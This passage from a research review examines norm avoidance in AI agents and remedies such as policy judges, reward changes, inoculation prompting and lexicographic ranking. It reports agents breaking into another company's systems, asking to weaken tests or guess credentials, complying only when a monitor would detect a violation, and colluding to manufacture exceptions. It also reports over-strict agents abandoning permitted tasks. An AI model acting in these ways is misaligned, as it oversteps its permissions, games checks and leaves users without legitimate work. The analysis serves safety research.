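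Designers can also check a task for conflicts before the agent starts. *SpecGuard* (2026) presents a program that translates a coding task's description and tests into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and tries to prove that no solution can satisfy both. A language model writes the translation, and the proof applies to the original task only if that translation is accurate.

A reporting option may not be enough to prevent norm avoidance. The airline agents could already transfer a passenger to a human. In one task, a passenger with a basic economy ticket wanted a new destination, and the expected response was a transfer. GPT-5 transferred the passenger in two of Cao's four runs and booked a separate reservation in the other two. The taxi that waited for evening had no conflict to report, because it could have delivered its passenger lawfully. It would have needed an instruction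 to report an exception before using it, so that someone could ask how the exception arose.

An agent can also use a reporting channel to obtain exceptions to a norm. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which studies when coding agents should ask for help, records some requests for permission to guess credentials, open protected files or weaken tests. As with the operator's override, granting such requests would give an agent that keeps learning a reason to make more of them.

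### Changing what training rewards

Besides adding instructions and reporting tools, which leave the trained model unchanged, a developer can change the rewards used in training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in which some tasks were impossible as configured. According to Gomez, OpenAI has since proposed rewarding agents in training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. Agents could then earn rewards for reporting a broken task, whereas previously they earned them only for a passing score. Like the care robot rewarded for each patient it helps, an agent could earn more by inventing cases, so someone would have to check its reports before rewarding them.

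The behaviour a developer rewards can also affect how a model acts in situations unlike the training task. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, a model trained to hack its rewards took part in unauthorised attacks in simulated versions of recent incidents, while the same model without that training never did.

Another approach, inoculation prompting, keeps the rewards and changes the instructions during training. The developer tells the model that a bad behaviour, such as reward hacking, is acceptable in this setting, hoping that the model won't then learn to misbehave in general. Anthropic has used the method when training models for release.

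Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested it on models they trained to imitate examples of misconduct, such as insecure code and obvious lies. The models behaved well in standard evaluations but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. Diluting the bad examples with good ones had a similar weakness. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when it had to answer in a code template.

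An inoculation prompt is in effect an exception to a norm, and these models learned to recognize the exception without learning its limits. An agent that did the same might act as if an exception applied whenever the wording seemed familiar. Dubiński and colleagues trained the models on examples rather than rewards, and the effect shrank but didn't disappear when their training more closely resembled Anthropic's.

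*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that a model penalised only for violations a monitor detects will comply only as long as compliance benefits it.

### Tracking responsibility when norms are in prose

Unlike the Lex methods, none of these experiments checked who created the situation that made a rule stop applying. To use those methods with a language model, a designer would first need a judge that can read a policy and a conversation.

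*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a possible starting point, a second model that reads the whole dialogue and checks every action that would alter a booking or order. It either passes the action or blocks it with an explanation. If a ticket had been upgraded from basic economy to economy, this model could correctly find that economy passengers may change flights and pass the change. For Lex, it would have to report separately that the agent had done what the basic economy rule forbids and that an upgrade had lifted the rule.

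Judges of this kind also misapply exceptions. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which some guard models correctly released an item that had an exception, then released a similar item that had none. Their summaries attributed the first item's exception, such as a manager's approval, to the second item. Such an error would make a real violation look permitted.

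The next step is to estimate how each action affects the exception. A Q-function learns this from many visits to the same state, but conversations hardly ever repeat and nobody can list all their states. Unlike a road, however, the booking database can be copied, so a program can try out alternatives. It could let the agent continue 20 times after upgrading the ticket and 20 times without upgrading, and count how often the ban stops applying in each case.

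That would easily expose the upgrade loophole, where the action lifts the ban every time. Detecting subtler influence would take many more runs. If the true chances were 10% and 20%, the difference estimated from 20 runs each would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point difference itself.

A program could set Lex's responsibility marker from the log, which would take less computation than estimating probabilities. The database shows that the ticket was basic economy until the agent's own command changed it. This method would miss cases where the agent persuaded the passenger to buy the upgrade on the airline's website. A separate program should keep the marker where the model can't change it, because agents write part of their own later context in notes and summaries, as *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* points out.

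Lex-C and Lex-O also need a list of goals. For a customer-service agent, these goals come from the customer, but the agent can influence them. It could ask whether the passenger would like a more comfortable seat, and a yes would make a contrived upgrade legitimate. One safeguard would be to count only wishes the passenger expressed before the agent suggested an upgrade.

Even a reliable marker wouldn't show whether the airline objects. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) lets agents revise their reading of a policy after corrections in pre-deployment tests. On tasks with deliberately incomplete policies, where existing memory methods almost always failed, this closed up to 82% of the gap to a human oracle. The method could teach an agent that an upgrade doesn't permit flight changes, provided that a tester had tried that route and corrected the agent.

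With these parts in place, a designer could have the model propose several plans and choose among them in Lex's order. This needs no retraining, but the choice is limited to the plans the model proposes. The designer could instead penalise self-caused non-compliance during training, but the model would then also learn from the judge's mistakes.

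## Checking that the corrected agent is still safe and useful

Correcting norm avoidance can also damage an agent's useful behaviour. Some of the penalties discussed earlier deter legitimate uses of an exception, and the rankings can make an agent give up its task. Neither problem shows up in a count of violations or avoided norms.

### Four measurements

A proper check would record four quantities for the same agent:

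- violations
- avoidance, meaning uses of an exception that the agent brought about without a good reason
- tasks completed
- legitimate exceptions used, out of all the situations where the exception was meant to apply

In an invented example, a delivery robot may drive on the pavement only when the road is blocked. It has 100 deliveries to make, and a fallen tree blocks the only road in 20 of them. The robot can also block a road itself by putting down a crate.

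| Robot (invented figures) | Violations | Avoidance | Deliveries completed | Legitimate exceptions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaves the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 20 |
| Stops at every obstacle | 0 | 0 | 80 of 100 | 0 of 20 |
| Puts down crates to use the pavement | 0 | 30 | 100 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Behaves as the designer intended | 0 | 0 | 100 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

The robot in the depot scores perfectly on the first two measures by doing nothing. The test has to put every robot in the same 100 situations, because if it counted only the fallen trees each robot met, the robot in the depot would have missed none.

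Neufeld and colleagues recorded three of these quantities in their 2026 Pac-Man tests. Under one set of norms, Pac-Man could always eat blue ghosts but never orange ones, so there was no avoidance to measure.

| Agent | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Permitted ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no norms | 1.85 | 1.85 | 84% | 1,490 |
| DQN, with norms | 0.05 | 1.90 | 90% | 1,214 |
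| PPO, no norms | 1.82 | 1.82 | 85% | 1,498 |
| PPO, with norms | 0.02 | 0.73 | 88% | 963 |

PPO committed fewer violations than the other norm-trained agent, but it also gave up 60% of the blue ghosts, which it was allowed to eat, probably because the information it received made the two ghost colours hard to tell apart. At 200 points each, the missing blue ghosts account for about 234 points of the 251-point gap between the two agents. When Neufeld and colleagues compare their agents with two rival methods, they list wins, scores and violations but not how many permitted ghosts each agent ate. Readers of that comparison therefore can't see that PPO had the fewest violations of the four methods partly because it was too cautious.

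### The price of a strict ranking

Neufeld and colleagues illustrate their warning about strict rankings with a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so if staying in the garage carries none, a strict ranking keeps the car there, whatever its user wants.

The Lex methods rank self-caused non-compliance above reward as well, so a small chance of something that isn't a violation can have the same effect. Suppose a car can reach a customer by a 2-kilometre street or a 20-kilometre ring road. On one day in 100, roadworks force traffic already in the street to drive over the pavement. The exception for blocked roads covers this, so the car would commit no violation. But by entering the street, the car raises the chance of the exception from 0 to 1%, which makes it responsible in Alcaraz's sense. Its expected self-caused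 non-compliance is −0.01 for the street and 0 for the ring road. Lex therefore takes the ring road, even if the longer trip reduces its reward by 1,000 points. If there were no ring road, the car would not set off. Lex-C makes the same choices, and so does Lex-O unless it has already earned an excuse.

Alcaraz says that in Cliff Walking, a standard exercise in which an agent has to walk past a drop, the "correct" path may be one that keeps the agent away from possible non-compliance. He doesn't work out how much reward the agent would lose by taking that path.

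Neufeld and colleagues do have some evidence on the downside of ranking norms strictly. In one Pac-Man test, the more important norm required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, and the less important one forbade eating orange ghosts. The researchers estimated how the best penalties would change as the ranking became stricter. Compliance with the first norm improved only slightly, while compliance with the second became much worse.

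### A margin of tolerance

Alcaraz's answer to excessive strictness is a variant he calls δ-lexicographic selection. At each rank, the agent keeps every action whose value is within a margin δ of the best one. Only the last objective, reward, has no margin. He illustrates it with three actions:

| Action | Expected violations (Q_V) | Expected reward (Q_R) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
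| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Strict selection chooses a. With a margin of 0.3, the agent keeps every action with a Q_V of at least −0.3, which rules out b. The agent then chooses c because it has the higher reward of the remaining two, accepting a 0.2 expected violation in return for 5 more points.

He also suggests setting the margin as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions. At 10%, the cut-off in this example would be −0.1 and the agent would again choose a. A weakness he doesn't mention is that this cut-off depends on the worst action available. If the agent also had an action with five expected violations, the margin would grow to 0.5 and c would become acceptable, although c had not changed.

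Alcaraz tested a fixed margin in Taxi-D, the version of the taxi game with a short cut over one pavement cell. With a margin of 1, the taxi took the short cut, committing one violation and earning a higher reward. The strictly ranked taxi didn't take it. (Alcaraz writes that this taxi stays "on the pavement", evidently a slip for the road.) Alcaraz's description of the margin as tolerating one violation is true only of this map, because the agent applies the margin afresh at every decision and Q_V counts only future violations. On a map with three such short cuts, the taxi could take all three.

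Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the trained agent's total loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the margin and γ is the discount factor. For a margin of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 100 violations. To lower it to one, the designer would need a margin of 0.01, which is far too small to admit action c.

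Designers also have a hard time knowing in advance which margin is safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that their method finds the best policy under the ranking if, among other conditions, the margin is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. They acknowledge that a designer generally can't know this difference beforehand. Tercan and Prabhu also note that such methods need very small margins.

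A margin seems more promising for self-caused non-compliance, though nobody appears to have tested one for this purpose. A margin of 0.05 at that rank would let the car use the street with the 1% chance of roadworks. It would still stop a tram from lingering and then speeding, because once the tram is late, speeding has a value of −1 and keeping to the limit a value of 0. A margin of 1, as in Taxi-D, would let the tram speed.

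### Noise and chance

Alcaraz proposes the margin partly to protect against estimates that have not settled. He doesn't discuss how errors in those estimates can also make an agent count as responsible by accident, which could stop it from doing its job.

Suppose a car can choose between two streets, each with a 10% chance that an accident will block the road ahead. With the learning rate of 0.05 that Alcaraz used for the taxi, its estimate for each street would keep moving around −0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the two would hardly ever be equal. If the car takes the street that currently has the worse estimate, it counts as responsible for any accident that follows and stops at the obstacle for good, even if the pavement is the only way through. All three of Alcaraz's methods pass this test, his Case 1, when there is no noise. A car that failed it in this way would still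 have a perfect record on violations and avoidance.

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, studied this kind of error in a small game where a spaceship delivers goods and returns with the payment. The agent has to find the fastest plan that succeeds at least 88% of the time. The right plan succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. Another plan averages only 8.5 units but succeeds just 85% of the time. If the agent overestimates the second plan's chance of success by 3 percentage points, it will choose that plan. A small error can mislead an ordinary Q-learning agent only into an action of nearly the same value, but here it leads to a very different result. They conclude that noisy estimates critically affect whether such methods settle on the right plan.

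To isolate the effect of noise, they reduced the learning rate to zero over the course of training so that the estimates could stabilise. The same step should help in judging responsibility, as would requiring a minimum difference in Q_D before the agent counts as responsible. Neither measure would correct errors in the facts. Neufeld and colleagues warn that a program that mislabels what is happening will punish innocent behaviour and miss real violations.

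Even with perfect estimates, Alcaraz's marker would not reflect that responsibility comes in degrees. If lingering raises a tram's risk of being late from 10% to 60% and never prevents a delay, five out of six delays among lingering trams would not have happened without the lingering. If it raises the risk only to 10.1%, the share is about one in 100, but the marker has the same value. Multiplying the penalty by this share would not help unless the designer also added a margin, because a strict ranking rejects −0.01 as firmly as −0.83.

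### Loopholes in the remedies

The estimate of self-caused non-compliance can also be too optimistic. Suppose a car chooses a street that may be blocked, and another norm forbids stopping on the road. If the street is blocked, the car can either stop, which is a violation, or drive on the pavement, which is permitted. It will drive on the pavement, because avoiding violations comes first. But Alcaraz's update takes the best value over all actions, including stopping, which complies with the pavement norm. The estimate for entering the street is therefore 0, as if the car were going to stop. This follows from Alcaraz's formula, though he doesn't discuss it. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the maximum only over actions that the higher-ranked objectives allow.

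Lex-O's excuse isn't tied to a particular norm, so a broad list of goals creates a loophole. This is also an inference from the published conditions. In the smart-grid example, suppose the designer lists sending a meter reading as a goal. Sending the reading is the best way to reach that goal, violates no norm, and leaves the household able to comply with every norm afterwards, so it earns an excuse, which the program stores. The household then deliberately uses less electricity and buys from the grid. Lex-O chooses this purchase because the excuse cancels the self-caused non-compliance and the purchase completes another goal. Without the meter reading, this would be the behaviour that Alcaraz wants to prevent in Case 3. The designer could close the loophole by granting an excuse only when the action that reaches the goal is also the one that defeats the norm.

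Alcaraz raises collaborative avoidance as a loophole but leaves it for future work. When two delivery cars take turns blocking a street for each other, each learns its Q_D with the other as part of the traffic, so each finds an exception it didn't create. If a tester examines one car at a time, both appear to do very well on all four measures. They complete their deliveries without violations or avoidance, and their trips along the pavement count as legitimate exceptions.

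Whether cars would learn this depends on their rewards. A car rewarded only for its own deliveries loses time by blocking a road, so it benefits only if the other car does the same for it. If a company instead rewards every car for the fleet's total deliveries, the cars have a direct reason to help each other. Lex-C and Lex-O would limit the problem because they prefer a fully compliant route if one reaches the same goals, regardless of which car caused the exception. They would still use the pavement where no such route exists.

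A tester could replace one car with an ordinary driver and see whether the other car still meets as many blocked roads. The tester could also judge responsibility for the cars' combined actions, but this would soon become impractical. If each car has eight actions, two cars have 64 combinations and five have 32,768.

### The claim about efficiency

Alcaraz writes in his thesis summary that experiments confirmed his strategies eliminated norm avoidance "without completely sacrificing efficiency". The evidence is the six small cases described earlier.

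The claim of eliminating norm avoidance is too strong for Lex, because its choice of the pavement in Case 2 counts as avoidance under Alcaraz's own definition. Lex-C and Lex-O show no norm avoidance in any of the six cases. Elsewhere in the thesis, Alcaraz writes more cautiously that no current method ensures the absence of norm avoidance.

As for efficiency, his results show which states each agent visited and whether he judged the path correct, but not how much reward the agent earned or how long it took. Going by the case descriptions, there are eight goals. Lex-O reaches all of them except the electricity purchase in Case 3, and Lex and Lex-C also miss the one in Case 4. So the agents remain useful, and "not completely" is accurate to that extent, but the results would not distinguish a detour of 2 kilometres from one of 200.

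The cases also omit the conditions under which the methods should lose the most efficiency. Because the cases contain no chance events, the agents never face a 1% risk that a strict ranking would make them avoid however much reward they lose, and random variation never disturbs their estimates. In their 2025 paper, Alcaraz and colleagues describe their comparison more modestly, as an analysis of how the approaches behave on benchmark examples and of each approach's constraints.

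### A better experiment

Alcaraz notes that researchers in this field often build an environment for a single paper and don't share it, and he calls for a public set of benchmarks. The code for his taxi game is already public, so a better test could build on it by adding chance events, such as accidents that close roads and passengers who appear at random. Some exceptions would then arise by chance and others only if the taxi caused them.

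The test should compare the Lex methods, each with and without a margin, against several simpler agents:

- one that does nothing
- one trained only on reward
- the norm-guided agent
- a norm-guided agent that pays a fixed charge whenever it uses an exception
- a norm-guided agent trained with every exception deleted

The last of these can't gain from creating an exception, so it shows what a designer can achieve without any special remedy. It can also help identify avoidance if the tester replays each game with this agent driving and the same accidents at the same times and places. If an exception appears in both games, the agent under test probably didn't cause it. If it appears only in the original game, someone should check whether the agent had a good reason. The tester shouldn't use the Lex methods' own responsibility marker for this, or the test would share the weakness of Byrd's spoofing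 study.

The agents also need to be tested on norms their designers have not seen. Other researchers could write several sets of norms, exceptions and goals. The designers would use one set to choose their margins and charges, then fix these settings and train new agents on the other sets. Retraining is necessary because agents trained with penalties can't simply take on new norms, as Neufeld and colleagues point out in their 2025 work on restraining bolts. The unseen sets should include an exception the agent can create by wasting something, an exception that requires a second vehicle, and a duty the agent can escape by staying away.

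Neufeld and colleagues set a good example by training 20 agents for each setting in their Pac-Man tests. They also evaluated their chosen penalties on newly trained agents, because the best result from the original search would have overstated how well the penalties worked. This matters because training runs vary a lot. When Pac-Man learned from images and had to eat a ghost early in the game, the agents won 65% of their games on average, but the best one won 86%.

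The comparison would take a modest amount of computing. Two million training steps in the taxi's world took Alcaraz about 10 minutes on a laptop. Training ten kinds of agent 20 times on each of five sets of norms makes 1,000 runs, which would take about a week at that speed. The Lex methods would take longer because they learn more Q-functions.

The testers should decide in advance what counts as success. For example, they could require the corrected agent to show at least 90% less avoidance than the norm-guided agent, complete at least 95% as many tasks, and use at least 95% of the legitimate exceptions. It should also complete more tasks than the agent without exceptions, since otherwise the designer might as well delete the exceptions.
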